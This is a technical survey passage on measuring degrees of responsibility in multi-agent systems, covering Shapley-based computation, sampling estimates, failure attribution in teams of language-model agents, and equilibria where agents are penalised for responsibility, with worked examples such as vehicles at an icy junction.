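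$$V_A^j(s)=\min_{b}\sum_{a}\sigma_A(s)(a)\sum_{s'}\Delta(s,(a,b),s')\,V_A^{j-1}(s')$$

Here $a$ runs over the joint actions of the coalition, $\sigma_A(s)(a)$ is the probability that its members take $a$, and $b$ runs over the joint actions of the free agents. The coalition value $v(A)$ is $V_A^k$ at the starting state. The state must record whether the outcome has occurred, as it does at the junction, where crashed vehicles stay in the crash state.

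A single decision-maker has no advantage over independent agents, even though it can use one coin toss to choose the actions of two vehicles and they can't. If it randomised, its result would be an average over the joint actions $b$, which can't be lower than the lowest value, so one definite action for each free agent is always enough.

We can illustrate the recursion by adding a road crew to the example of the courier who has two hours to cross a mountain pass. Waiting for an hour now gets her across with probability 0.5 if the crew ploughs the road and 0.2 if it doesn't. Whatever the crew does, taking the old track still gets her across with probability 0.6 and otherwise ends her journey. In the profile, she always waits and the crew never ploughs. The outcome of interest is that she fails to arrive.

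| Who keeps to their strategy | Lowest probability of failure, one hour left | Two hours left |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 |
| Courier | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Crew | 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |

In the last two rows, the courier is free. With one hour left, her best choice is to take the track, which fails with probability 0.4. With two hours left, her best choice is to wait first, because she can still take the track later. The Shapley formula gives her a degree of 0.185 and the crew 0.255, which add up to 0.64 − 0.20 = 0.44.

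If the profile is memoryless, the calculation also gives the degrees for every shorter horizon without extra computation. With a one-hour deadline, they are 0.25 for the courier and 0.15 for the crew, which reverses their order. A free courier would then take the track at once, and ploughing would make no difference to her.

### What the exact calculation costs

Twenty agents form 1,048,576 coalitions, and each further agent doubles the number. If computing one coalition value takes a millisecond, computing all of them takes 17 minutes for 20 agents, 12 days for 30 and 35 years for 40. Mu and Najib's algorithm handles one agent at a time, so running it for all 20 agents would compute every coalition value 20 times. Storing the values avoids this and needs only about 8 megabytes.

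Mu and Najib prove that the calculation is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input. Their algorithm needs little memory because it keeps only a running total as it moves from one coalition to the next. An algorithm that uses little memory can still take exponential time, but the result doesn't rule out a faster method.

The size of the input also matters. If 20 vehicles meet at a junction and each can brake or not, the transition table needs entries for 1,048,576 joint actions in that state, so there are no more coalitions than table entries. The number of coalitions is a greater obstacle when the game has a short description, as when agents act in turn. The proof also treats each coalition value as computable in polynomial time. This holds if we measure the horizon by its value, not by its number of digits. A horizon of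 1,000,000 has seven digits but requires a million rounds of backward induction.

Implementations of the algorithm should use the weights from Mu and Najib's definition of the degree, because the weight in their pseudocode lacks a factorial. With two agents, the pseudocode gives a weight of 1/2 to the empty coalition and 0 to the coalition containing only the other agent. Vehicle 1 would then get a degree of 0.24 at the icy junction instead of 0.64.

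Computing the exact degrees does not always require evaluating every coalition. Adding an agent never lowers a coalition's value, so if $v(A)$ equals $v(N)$, every coalition containing $A$ has the same value. If $v(\varnothing)$ equals $v(N)$, all the degrees are 0 and two calculations are enough. When agents are interchangeable, a coalition's value depends only on its size, so the 100 fishermen require at most 101 coalition values instead of about $10^{30}$.

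### Sampling orders of agents

Without such a shortcut, we can estimate an agent's degree from a random sample of orders. We draw an order, find what the agent adds when it joins those who come before it, and average the results. Since every contribution lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. With $m$ independent orders,

$$P\bigl(|\text{estimate}-D_i|\ge\varepsilon\bigr)\le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

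For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05 when $\varepsilon=0.05$. This requires $m\ge\ln(40)/0.005$, or 738 orders, regardless of the number of agents. No contribution exceeds the attributable value, so we need fewer orders when the attributable value is small. If it is 0.36, we need 96.

Each order provides a contribution for every agent, so we can use the same sample for all of them. A sample of 1,337 orders is enough for 95% confidence that the estimates for all 20 agents are within 0.05 of their true degrees. Each order needs 19 new coalition values, for a total of about 25,000, or 2.4% of the number needed for the exact calculation.

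An error of 0.05 is large for 20 agents, though, because their average degree is also 0.05 if they share an attributable value of 1. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes 25 times as many orders and about 635,000 coalition values, so we might as well compute the degrees exactly. With 40 agents, the exact calculation is infeasible, so we have to sample.

These figures assume exact coalition values. If we can only simulate the game, we have to estimate the values as well. This adds little difficulty when we know the free agents' best strategies, because we can run the game once with the agent in the coalition and once without it, and average the differences over many orders. Each difference is now between −1 and 1, so the bound rises to 2,952 orders.

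Estimating the degrees is harder when we don't know the best strategies. Using a strategy that isn't the best gives too high a coalition value. Choosing the best-looking of several simulated strategies can give too low a value, because we tend to pick one that was lucky. For example, if two strategies both fail half the time and we simulate each 100 times, the lower of the two estimated failure rates will average about 0.47. Sampling more orders doesn't remove either bias. If each coalition value may be off by up to 0.02, an agent's degree may be off by up to 0.04, even after averaging over all the orders.

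### Responsibility of states

Engineers may want to know which part of a system to repair, not which agent to hold responsible. A model checker, a program that tests whether a system has a required property, can produce a run that ends in a forbidden state. In *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Using General Power Indices*, Baier, van den Bossche and colleagues (2024) divide responsibility for such a run among the system's states. Their systems involve no chance. A coalition of states can choose where the run goes next from each of its members, while states on the recorded run that are outside the coalition repeat their recorded moves. The coalition has value 1 if it can guarantee that the run avoids the forbidden state.

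The run doesn't show what choices would have been made in the states it never visited. The optimistic version assumes that those choices would help avoid the bad outcome, and the pessimistic version assumes that they would hinder this. In one example, switch 1 sends a train to switch 2, which sends it onto an unfinished line. Switch 1 could instead have sent it to switch 3, which also leads to either the right line or the unfinished one.

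| Version | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Pessimistic | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If each switch were an agent with a known strategy, we wouldn't have to choose between the optimistic and pessimistic shares. The coalition values would give the optimistic shares if switch 3 would have sent the train the right way, and the pessimistic shares otherwise.

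The optimistic version takes polynomial time. If a coalition of states can avoid the forbidden state, the member that leaves the recorded run at the latest point could have avoided it alone, because the run reaches that member anyway. We therefore only have to test whether each state could avoid the forbidden state alone, and those that pass share the responsibility equally. The pessimistic version can distinguish between responsible states but is much harder to compute. Deciding whether a state's share is above 0 is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Computing the share is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP-complete problem.

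Baier and colleagues built a tool that computes the shares exactly for small systems and estimates them for larger ones by sampling coalitions. Since the Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, the tool samples each size equally often. They ran it on a laptop, 20 times per system, and measured how much the estimates differed from a reference value.

| System | States | Standard deviation after 1 second | After 60 seconds |
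|---|---|---|---|
| Switches at Dresden station | 54 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| Message protocol | 297 | 0.0304 | 0.0038 |
| Anonymous message routing | 1,198 | 0.0120 | 0.0018 |
| Eight generals coordinating an attack | 1,280 | 0.0909 | 0.0104 |

The last deviation is more than ten times the average share, which is below 0.001 because the shares of the 1,280 states add up to 1. An estimate with this deviation can pick out a state with a large share but can't rank the rest. For the larger systems, the reference value was the average of the 60-second runs, so the deviation measures how much the estimates vary but not whether they are right.

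Grouping states reduces computation time, because the time then grows exponentially only with the number of groups. A file-transfer system with 5,192 states was too large to sample adequately in a minute. With its states in 64 groups, one second of sampling brought the deviation down to 0.0006.

But grouping also changes the shares. When Baier and colleagues replaced switch 3 with five switches, any of which could have saved the train, switch 1 had a pessimistic share of 0.357. Treating the five as one group brought it back to 1/6, although switch 1 did the same thing in both cases. With five separate switches, at least one of them is more likely to have joined the coalition before switch 1, so switch 1 makes a difference in more orders. Groups should therefore reflect who controls the states, not just what is feasible to compute.

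### Switching to a safe policy

In judging each stage of a recorded accident, Niu and colleagues assume that everyone acts safely from the next stage on, which makes the calculation easier. Let $Q(s,a,t)$ be the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state when the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$ with $t$ stages left. It satisfies

$$Q(s,a,t)=\sum_{s'}\Delta(s,a,s')\,\min_{a'}Q(s',a',t-1)$$

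The later stages are the same for every coalition, so one table of $Q$ can be used for all of them. Mu and Najib's method requires a separate backward induction for each coalition.

The table grows quickly with the number of vehicles because each state records where every vehicle is. Computation took 1.55 and 3 seconds for the two simulated accidents with two vehicles. The accident with three vehicles took 88 seconds and used about 17 times as much memory as the larger of the two-vehicle cases.

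The convenient assumption also shifts responsibility away from whoever made the earlier mistake. Suppose that on a dry road vehicle 1 decides whether to brake, vehicle 2 decides one step later, and neither brakes. At the first stage, vehicle 1's failure counts as harmless because vehicle 2 is assumed to brake next. At the second stage, only vehicle 2 can still prevent the crash, so it gets all the responsibility, whereas Mu and Najib's measure would divide it equally.

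For larger groups, Niu and colleagues look for agents who, by changing only their own action, could have reduced the risk by at least a chosen amount, and divide the responsibility among those agents only. The search takes time proportional to the number of agents, but it misses the two lorry drivers blocking the lane, since neither could have cleared it alone. A second shortcut ignores distant agents, and its error is guaranteed to stay within a limit if agents' influence on one another falls exponentially with distance. The tests used at most three vehicles, so they don't show how well either shortcut works in heavy traffic.

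### Tracing the effect of one action

Sometimes we know which action we would like to have changed and want to know how that change would have produced its effect. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulate a clinician and an AI system treating a patient with sepsis. The AI system recommends each treatment, and the clinician can overrule it. In one run the treatment fails, but it would have succeeded with probability 0.82 if the clinician had overruled the AI system at step 10.

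Part of this effect would have come from the patient's changed condition and part from what the clinician and the AI system would have done differently afterwards. To separate them, let $Y_0$ be the actual outcome, $Y_1$ the expected outcome if only the later actions had changed in response, and $Y_2$ the expected outcome if the patient's condition had responded as well. Then

$$Y_2-Y_0=(Y_1-Y_0)+(Y_2-Y_1)$$

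The later actions account for 0.374 and the patient's condition for 0.446. The Shapley value divides the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI system. A separate rule divides the 0.446 among the patient's successive states, according to how much knowing each state would reduce uncertainty about the effect.

The split of credit between actions and states depends on which we change first. Suppose a patient would recover only if both the condition (a state) and the later treatment (an action) changed. Whichever we change second then gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders would treat actions and states alike, as the Shapley value already does with the agents.

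Triantafyllou and colleagues generated 600 failed treatments and found 8,728 alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. The sum of the clinician's and the AI system's separate effects differed from their joint effect by as much as 95%. The Shapley shares always add up to the effect being divided, as the theory guarantees. A more informative result is that, as we would expect, the clinician's share fell to zero as the clinician came to accept every recommendation.

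Their other test has a large language model (LLM) direct two agents that deliver objects in a grid. When the second agent disobeys and picks up a green object instead of a pink one, the LLM planner changes its delivery instructions. The planner still gets no share of the effect, because new instructions change nothing if the second agent's actions stay as they were, and if those actions change, they already include the agent's response to the instructions. If strategies were held fixed instead of actions, a planner could get a share, because an obedient agent would follow whatever instructions it received. This difference matters in any team whose leader acts only by sending messages.

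All these figures also depend on an assumption about chance, because the transition probabilities don't determine what would have happened in a single run. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume, roughly, that the ranking of possible results by luck is the same whatever the agents do. Under this assumption, vehicle 2's failure to brake at the icy junction gets the same 0.4 as in the single-run calculation. They note that such assumptions often fail in practice and suggest reporting a range.

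### Failures in teams of language-model agents

Developers now build teams of LLM agents that divide up a task and exchange messages. When a team fails, someone has to read the log to find out where it went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether an LLM could do this. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 teams trying to answer real-world questions. A program designed most of the teams, each for a particular question. Another, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team of five agents.

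A decisive error is an action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, the goal is to find the earliest. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to find the responsible agent and step in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time until it found an error, or repeatedly chose the half that contained the error. The table averages the results over both kinds of team, with and without the right answer to the original question.

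| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report for the best method, 53.5% for finding the agent and 14.2% for finding the step, come from two different methods. Combining them, by finding the agent from the whole log and then checking its steps one by one, gave 57% and 12% on the hand-built team. In logs of more than about 90 steps, all three methods almost never found the step. The models tested are now old, so these results are a poor guide to what current models can do, but it is still difficult to decide what counts as the right answer.

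Part of that difficulty comes from the definition. Zhang and colleagues assume that after the correction, the later actions are corrected too. Taken literally, this makes almost any early mistake decisive, because the later mistakes that ruined the task are also removed. *ReCast* (2026) instead has the team continue from the corrected step, so later mistakes can still occur.

Choosing the earliest decisive error also gives one agent all the responsibility. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps this rule while acknowledging that several steps may qualify. In the example where vehicle 1 has to brake before vehicle 2, the rule assigns all responsibility to vehicle 1, the opposite of what Niu and colleagues' method does. If two agents make independent errors and either is enough to ruin the task, correcting only one doesn't help, so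 there is no decisive error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines the views of several annotators, which seems more suitable for such cases. It also uses another LLM to score the explanations as well as the chosen steps.

To get better labels, someone has to make the correction and see what happens. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) that reading a log can't show whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. They describe a successor to the benchmark, Who&When Pro, with 12,326 labels. Its makers replay the start of a run and inject one error, so they know where the fault lies. But natural failures may have several causes instead of one planted error. Developers have also trained specialised models such as AgenTracer, which *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*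 (2026) describes as a small LLM trained on about 2,500 failures with labelled steps.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) replaces one step of a failed run, reruns the rest and checks whether the task now succeeds. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns the agent's choice at a given step and measures how the outcome probabilities change. It uses Shapley values when several steps interact. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Shah has tested it only on two artificial models whose causes were known in advance.

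### When there is no written strategy and no exact replay

To compute a coalition value, we need each member's probability of every action in every state. An LLM agent has no table of these probabilities. We can estimate them for one conversation by giving the agent the same text repeatedly and sampling its replies, but we can't do this for every conversation it might have.

Finding the best alternative is even harder. A vehicle can brake or not brake, but an LLM agent can write any text, so we can't search for the replies that make failure least likely. Sampling the agent again doesn't solve this, because an agent that always makes the same mistake will repeat it. The outcome then doesn't change and the agent seems to have had no influence, just as a vehicle that never brakes would seem to have no responsibility for a crash.

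A practical solution is to choose a replacement for each agent in advance, such as a stronger model or the same model with better instructions. Coalition members stay as they were, and replacements take over from the other agents. Magentic-One has five agents, which gives 32 coalitions. Estimating each failure rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 738 runs per coalition, or 23,616 in total. The degrees then measure how much worse the agents did than their replacements, which may not be the best available. A replacement can also do worse than the original agent, so contributions may be negative.

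Re-running the team from the middle of a failed task also requires restoring its environment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in a benchmark whose tools fail at random, using a fixed program instead of an LLM. They saved 24 states and compared runs from the restored copies with the original runs. Nine of the 24 differed when the tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 differed when the tools failed 20% of the time. The copies did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Restoring that position made all 24 match.

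Comparing the copies with each other would not have revealed the problem, because they agreed in all 24 cases. The differences didn't change the final score in any of the tests, but no LLM took part, so it isn't known how much they would affect a real team. Websites and other people's computers are also much harder to restore than a benchmark, and LLMs provided over the internet may not give exactly repeatable replies.

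How much this matters depends on which degree we want. For a strategy profile, the restored runs only need the right probabilities, so we can repeat them and average. For a single run, we need to know what would have happened with the same luck, which requires an exact replay or an assumption like that of Triantafyllou and colleagues. Averages also need many repetitions. In one study that Pakhomov and Nijkamp review, researchers compared two versions of an agent's history at 590 points, with three to five continuations of each version. That may be enough to estimate an average over all the points, but for any single point, Hoeffding's bound with five continuations allows an error of about 0.6.

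Correcting only what the agent has read can also leave it in a situation that could never have arisen. Suppose an agent deletes a file by mistake, and the developers erase the deletion from its log without restoring the file. The agent then continues with the file missing and no record of the deletion. To find the whole effect of the mistake, the developers would have to restart from a state saved before the deletion.

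## Agents that treat responsibility as a cost

Since we can compute the degrees of responsibility before anyone acts, an agent could consider its own degree when choosing a strategy. Mu and Najib represent this with a utility that subtracts a penalty for responsibility from the agent's expected reward:

$$u_i(\sigma)=E[\text{reward}_i\mid\sigma]-\lambda\,D_i(\sigma)$$

The number $\lambda$ is a price. It is how much reward the agent would give up to lower its degree of responsibility by 1.

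Each agent's best strategy may depend on what the others do, so Mu and Najib look for a Nash equilibrium, a strategy profile in which no agent can increase its utility by changing only its own strategy. They treat an equilibrium as both a prediction of how such agents would behave and advice on how they should.

### The price at which vehicle 2 brakes

In Mu and Najib's example, vehicle 1 gets a reward of 3 for braking at the icy junction and 2 for not braking. Vehicle 2 gets 1 for braking and 3 for not braking. A crash costs vehicle 1 a further 3 and vehicle 2 a further 1. If they brake with probabilities $x_1$ and $x_2$, the risk of a crash is $(1-0.8x_1)(1-0.4x_2)$, so their utilities are

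$$u_1=2+x_1-3(1-0.8x_1)(1-0.4x_2)-\lambda(1-x_1)(0.64-0.16x_2)$$

$$u_2=3-2x_2-(1-0.8x_1)(1-0.4x_2)-\lambda(1-x_2)(0.24-0.16x_1)$$

Vehicle 1 always brakes. Braking earns it more, makes a crash less likely and lowers its degree of responsibility, whatever vehicle 2 does.

Vehicle 2 has to choose between saving time and avoiding responsibility. Given that vehicle 1 brakes, its options are as follows.

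| Vehicle 2's choice | Expected reward | Degree | Utility if λ = 10 | Utility if λ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Don't brake | 2.80 | 0.08 | 2.00 | 0.40 |

Braking lowers vehicle 2's expected reward by 1.92 and its degree of responsibility by 0.08, so it prefers to brake only if $\lambda$ is above 1.92/0.08 = 24. If $\lambda$ is below 24, in the only equilibrium vehicle 1 brakes and vehicle 2 doesn't, and the crash risk is 0.2. If $\lambda$ is above 24, both brake and the risk is 0.12. At exactly 24, vehicle 2 is indifferent.

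Vehicle 2 brakes only if $\lambda$ is above 24, because its braking achieves little when vehicle 1 already brakes. Vehicle 2 loses 2 units in time by braking and lowers the crash risk by 0.08, from 0.2 to 0.12, so braking is worthwhile only if a crash does more than 2/0.08 = 25 units of harm in total. Vehicle 2 already counts its own loss of 1, which leaves 24 for everyone else. It therefore makes the right choice here if we set $\lambda$ equal to the harm that a crash does to others.

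Mu and Najib report a different equilibrium for $\lambda=10$, in which the vehicles brake with probabilities 0.42 and 0.625. The crash risk would then be about 0.5. This profile solves their printed equations, but those equations contradict the paper's definitions. Their formula for the crash risk is $0.2x_1(1-x_2)$, which is 0 when neither vehicle brakes, although their earlier example correctly gives 1. Their expressions also make vehicle 1's degree 0 under every profile and vehicle 2's degree −0.12 when both brake.

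The printed rewards also leave out part of vehicle 2's expected reward when only vehicle 1 brakes. The printed value is 0.4, or 0.2 × (3 − 1), which counts what vehicle 2 earns when it crashes but not the 3 it earns the other 80% of the time. With the utilities above, vehicle 1 could gain about 4.8 by always braking instead of following the reported equilibrium.

### Where the equilibrium method fails

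To find equilibria in which agents randomise, Mu and Najib rely on utility being linear in an agent's own strategy. If a vehicle brakes with probability $x$, its utility must be $x$ times its utility from braking plus $1-x$ times its utility from not braking. An agent then randomises only between actions that give it equal utility, so we can find the equilibrium by setting those utilities equal.

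The paper claims that utility is linear whenever the outcome is reaching or avoiding a state. This is true at the icy junction, but not in general.

One reason is that an agent may return to the same state. Consider again the courier who has two hours to cross a mountain pass, this time without a road crew. Waiting for an hour gets her across with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves her where she was. Suppose that the old track now gets her across with probability 0.7 and otherwise ends her journey. If she is memoryless and waits with probability $p$ each hour, she fails to arrive with probability

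$$0.3(1-p)+0.5p\,\bigl(0.3(1-p)+0.5p\bigr)=0.3-0.15p+0.1p^2$$

This is lowest at $p=0.75$, where she fails with probability 0.244, compared with 0.25 if she always waits and 0.3 if she always takes the track. If she cares only about her responsibility for failing, she should randomise between two options that are not equally good. Mu and Najib's equations miss this strategy because they require the two utilities to be equal.

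A step counter removes this difficulty. She can then wait during the first hour and take the track in the second, which fails with probability only 0.15. With the counter, no state occurs twice, so the probability of failure is linear in each of her choices when the others are held fixed.

The minimum in the coalition value causes a different problem, which a step counter doesn't solve. When agent $i$ makes a single choice, the probability of the outcome is linear in $i$'s strategy for any fixed reply by the free agents. The coalition value is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave in $i$'s strategy. When $i$ itself is free, the coalition value doesn't depend on its strategy. The degree $D_i$ is therefore concave too, and subtracting $\lambda D_i$ makes the utility convex. An agent with a convex utility never gains by randomising and may lose.

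At the icy junction, braking is always the safest reply, so only one line matters. On the narrow road, where the vehicles collide unless both choose left or both choose right, the safest reply depends on what the other vehicle does. If vehicle 1 chooses left with probability $x$, a free vehicle 2 picks the side that vehicle 1 is more likely to choose, and

$$v(\{1\})=\min(x,\,1-x)$$

This is 0 if vehicle 1 always chooses the same side and 0.5 if it tosses a coin.

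Suppose vehicle 1 gets a reward of 1 if the two vehicles pass safely, and vehicle 2 gets 1 if they collide, because its driver wants the insurance payout. Without a penalty, the only equilibrium is for both to choose left or right by tossing a coin. When both do this with $\lambda=1$, each has a degree of responsibility of 0.25 and a utility of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. If vehicle 1 always chooses left instead, the risk of a collision stays at 0.5, but vehicle 1's degree falls to 0, so its utility rises to 0.5. Vehicle 2 can gain the same amount in the same way.

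Whatever the other vehicle does, each vehicle does worse by randomising than by choosing the better side. But if each settles on a side, vehicle 1 gains by switching when they would collide, and vehicle 2 gains by switching when they would pass, so there is no equilibrium. The same holds for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 2. Once $\lambda$ reaches 2, vehicle 2 no longer gains by causing a collision, because the penalty for its degree of 0.5 would be at least as large as the reward. Choosing the same side is then an equilibrium.

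Mu and Najib's equations would still return the two coin tosses, because left and right have the same utility against a coin toss and the equations never compare either of them with randomising. The method can therefore produce a false equilibrium as well as miss a best reply.

In their proof, they mistakenly infer linearity from the fact that some deterministic strategy is always best for reaching or avoiding a state. A convex function also has its highest value at a deterministic strategy, so this fact doesn't make the function linear. Their proof that polynomial memory is enough to compute an equilibrium depends on the same equations, so it doesn't cover games like the narrow road.

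When utilities are convex, we can correct the test by comparing each agent's utility under the profile with its utility from every deterministic alternative. The corrected test would reject the coin tosses, and a program that uses it must be able to report that no equilibrium exists.

### How sharing weakens the incentive

Even when the equilibrium is correct, an agent's penalty may not reflect how much harm it could prevent. Suppose vehicle 1's driver ignores the ice and never brakes. If vehicle 2 brakes, the risk falls by 0.4, from 1 to 0.6, but vehicle 2's degree of responsibility falls by only 0.24. Vehicle 1's degree falls by the other 0.16, from 0.64 to 0.48, even though vehicle 1 does nothing differently.

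Braking leaves vehicle 2 worse off by 1.6, because it loses 2 in time and gains 0.4 from having fewer crashes. Braking prevents a crash 40% of the time, so it is worthwhile overall if a crash does more than 4 units of harm to others. But with $\lambda$ set equal to that harm, vehicle 2 brakes only if $0.24\lambda$ exceeds 1.6, which requires a harm above 6.67. If the harm is between 4 and 6.67, vehicle 2 drives on when it should brake.

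The gap grows with the number of agents. Suppose ten factories pollute a river, the fish die only if all ten do, and losing the fish does 100 units of harm. Any one factory could save the fish by spending 20 to stop polluting. If all ten pollute, each has a degree of responsibility of 0.1, so with $\lambda=100$ a factory that stops avoids a penalty of only 10. Every factory therefore does better by polluting, whatever the others do, so all ten pollute and the fish die.

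People may react similarly to shared responsibility. *Regret blame and division of responsibility in games*, by Vravosinos, argues that a player may feel less regret about a result that other players helped cause than about one that depended only on the player's own choice and luck.

The penalty can also make an agent choose the more dangerous action. When vehicle 2 picked a side at random on the narrow road, stopping was safer for vehicle 1 than pulling over but raised its degree of responsibility from 0.05 to 0.2. A vehicle penalized for responsibility would need an extra $0.15\lambda$ in reward before it would stop. Mu and Najib suggest combining responsibility with the rewards of agents that learn by trial and error. Such agents could learn to prefer pulling over.

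We could instead charge each agent for its contribution when it joins the coalition last, $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$. The second term doesn't depend on the agent's own strategy, so when the agent changes strategy, its charge changes by the same amount as the actual risk. Vehicle 2 would brake whenever the harm to others exceeded 4, and at least one factory would stop polluting in any equilibrium where the factories don't randomise. The charge also avoids the minimum that made utility convex. But the charges don't add up to the attributable value, so they are better suited to guiding agents' decisions than to dividing that value among them.

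This alternative fails when the two lorries both block the lane, because neither driver can clear it alone and so neither reduces their penalty by leaving. With the Shapley penalty, a driver who leaves lowers their own degree of responsibility from 0.5 to 0 and raises the other driver's from 0.5 to 1. If $\lambda$ is more than twice the cost of moving, both drivers leave and the lane is cleared, even though the penalty exaggerates what one driver can achieve alone.

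The horizon also affects the incentive to take care. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 1 extra per trip by hurrying and must hurry on every trip or on none. For a single trip, taking care lowers its degree of responsibility by 0.04, so it takes care if $\lambda$ is above 25. If the outcome is dropping at least one load in 40 trips, the threshold rises to 74. For 500 trips it is about 76,000, because even a careful robot will almost certainly drop something. Penalizing the robot separately for each trip keeps the threshold at 25.

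### Ratios and limits

Earlier, Mu and colleagues combined rewards with responsibility in PATL+R, a logic for stating what groups of agents can achieve, with what probability and with how much responsibility. They also look for a Nash equilibrium, but their penalty uses the ratios for active and passive responsibility instead of Shapley shares. A ratio can stay high even when the outcome is very unlikely, so reducing the risk doesn't always reduce the penalty.

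Their method has the same problem with linearity. One of their examples contains the square of an agent's action probability, so the agent's utility can't be linear in that probability. Another example sets the weight on responsibility to 0, so it doesn't show how caring about responsibility would change the agents' choices.

A designer who doesn't want to choose how heavily to penalize responsibility can instead require an agent's degree of responsibility to stay below a given number. Mu and Najib's logic, PATL-SR, can express this requirement. If vehicle 1 always brakes, limiting vehicle 2's degree to 0.05 means $0.08(1-x_2)$ can be at most 0.05, so vehicle 2 must brake at least 37.5% of the time. To check such a limit, we should use the original definition of the degree, because the version published with PATL-SR subtracts the wrong coalition value, lacks a factorial, and always gives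 0 with two agents.

### Anticipating responsibility without probabilities

Finding an equilibrium requires knowing every agent's rewards. *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2025) instead takes the point of view of one agent that knows only what its environment, including all other agents, might do. Outcomes are statements about finite histories, written in the temporal logic LTLf, and the model has no probabilities.

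An agent anticipates weak passive responsibility if its strategy could lead to the outcome in some case where another strategy would have avoided it. It anticipates strong passive responsibility if some alternative would have avoided the outcome in such a case and never done worse in any other. An agent that anticipates only the weak kind has an excuse, because any alternative that does better in one case does worse in another.

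In one example, an agent has to make sure that a plant gets water exactly once, and it might rain. If the agent never waters the plant, it anticipates weak responsibility because the weather may stay dry, but not strong responsibility because watering could be a mistake if it rains. If the agent waters it both day and night, it anticipates strong responsibility, because the plant always gets too much water, while doing nothing would sometimes work and could never be worse.

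De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent can always avoid anticipating strong responsibility but often can't avoid anticipating weak responsibility. On the narrow road, whichever side a vehicle chooses, the other side might have avoided a crash. Neither choice involves strong responsibility, which seems fair when the vehicles can't communicate. On the dry road, braking always prevents a crash, so a vehicle that brakes anticipates neither kind of responsibility.

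Checking for strong responsibility can take much longer than checking for weak responsibility. In the worst case, the time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the outcome's formula, as $2^{2^n}$ does, whereas checking for weak responsibility needs only polynomial memory. For both, the time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the environment's description.

They also apply the two definitions after the event, where a theorem seems to conflict with the definition. Suppose the agent waters the plant in the morning and it rains at night. Watering would have worked in dry weather, so it was a reasonable choice beforehand, and by the definition the agent has no strong responsibility. But the theorem compares strategies only in environments that fit what happened. In all of these, watering in the morning leads to rain at night, so doing nothing looks strictly better and the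 agent becomes strongly responsible. The same argument works for any recorded history, so under the theorem weak and strong responsibility always coincide after the event. We therefore have to use the definition if a choice that was reasonable beforehand is to excuse the agent.

### Minimising regret

Agents often care about more than one outcome. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) ranks an agent's values by importance and compares histories by the most important values first, using less important ones only to break ties. An agent is passively responsible for the differences between what happened and what another of its strategies would have produced, with the other agents' strategies held fixed.

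This is closely related to regret, which measures how much worse an agent's result was than the best it could have achieved given the others' behaviour. Parker, Grandi and Lorini prove that a strategy minimises the worst passive responsibility an agent could incur exactly when it minimises the agent's worst possible regret. In *Anticipating Responsibility for Plan Selection* (2023), Parker had already used anticipated responsibility to choose plans that minimise regret, and tested the approach experimentally.

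They also define a weaker notion of responsibility, under which an agent is excused for not choosing an alternative if its own choice would have been better against some possible behaviour of the other agents. An agent minimises this kind of responsibility exactly when its strategy is non-dominated, meaning that no alternative is at least as good in every case and better in some.

The dry-road example shows why the excuse isn't enough. Suppose each vehicle's most important value is avoiding a crash and its second is getting through without delay.

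| Vehicle 1's choice | If vehicle 2 brakes | If vehicle 2 doesn't brake | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Safe but delayed | Safe but delayed | A delay |
| Don't brake | Safe and on time | Crash | A crash |

Both choices are non-dominated, because not braking is better if vehicle 2 brakes. A vehicle that drives on and crashes could therefore be excused on the grounds that it would have saved time if the other had stopped. Minimising regret rules this out, since a delay is a smaller regret than a crash. Parker, Grandi and Lorini recommend minimising both kinds of responsibility and prove that there is always a strategy that does so, which in this case is to brake.

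This approach doesn't require a penalty for responsibility, but it can't weigh a small risk against a large benefit. Under it, vehicle 1 should brake even if vehicle 2 stops 999 times out of 1,000, however long the delay. Parker, Grandi and Lorini acknowledge that a strategy with a slightly higher worst regret may do much better overall, but their model has no probabilities, so it can't define "overall". At the icy junction, where we know the probabilities, a penalty lets the vehicles weigh the chance of a crash against the delay from braking, as long as the penalty reflects the harm that each vehicle's choice would prevent.
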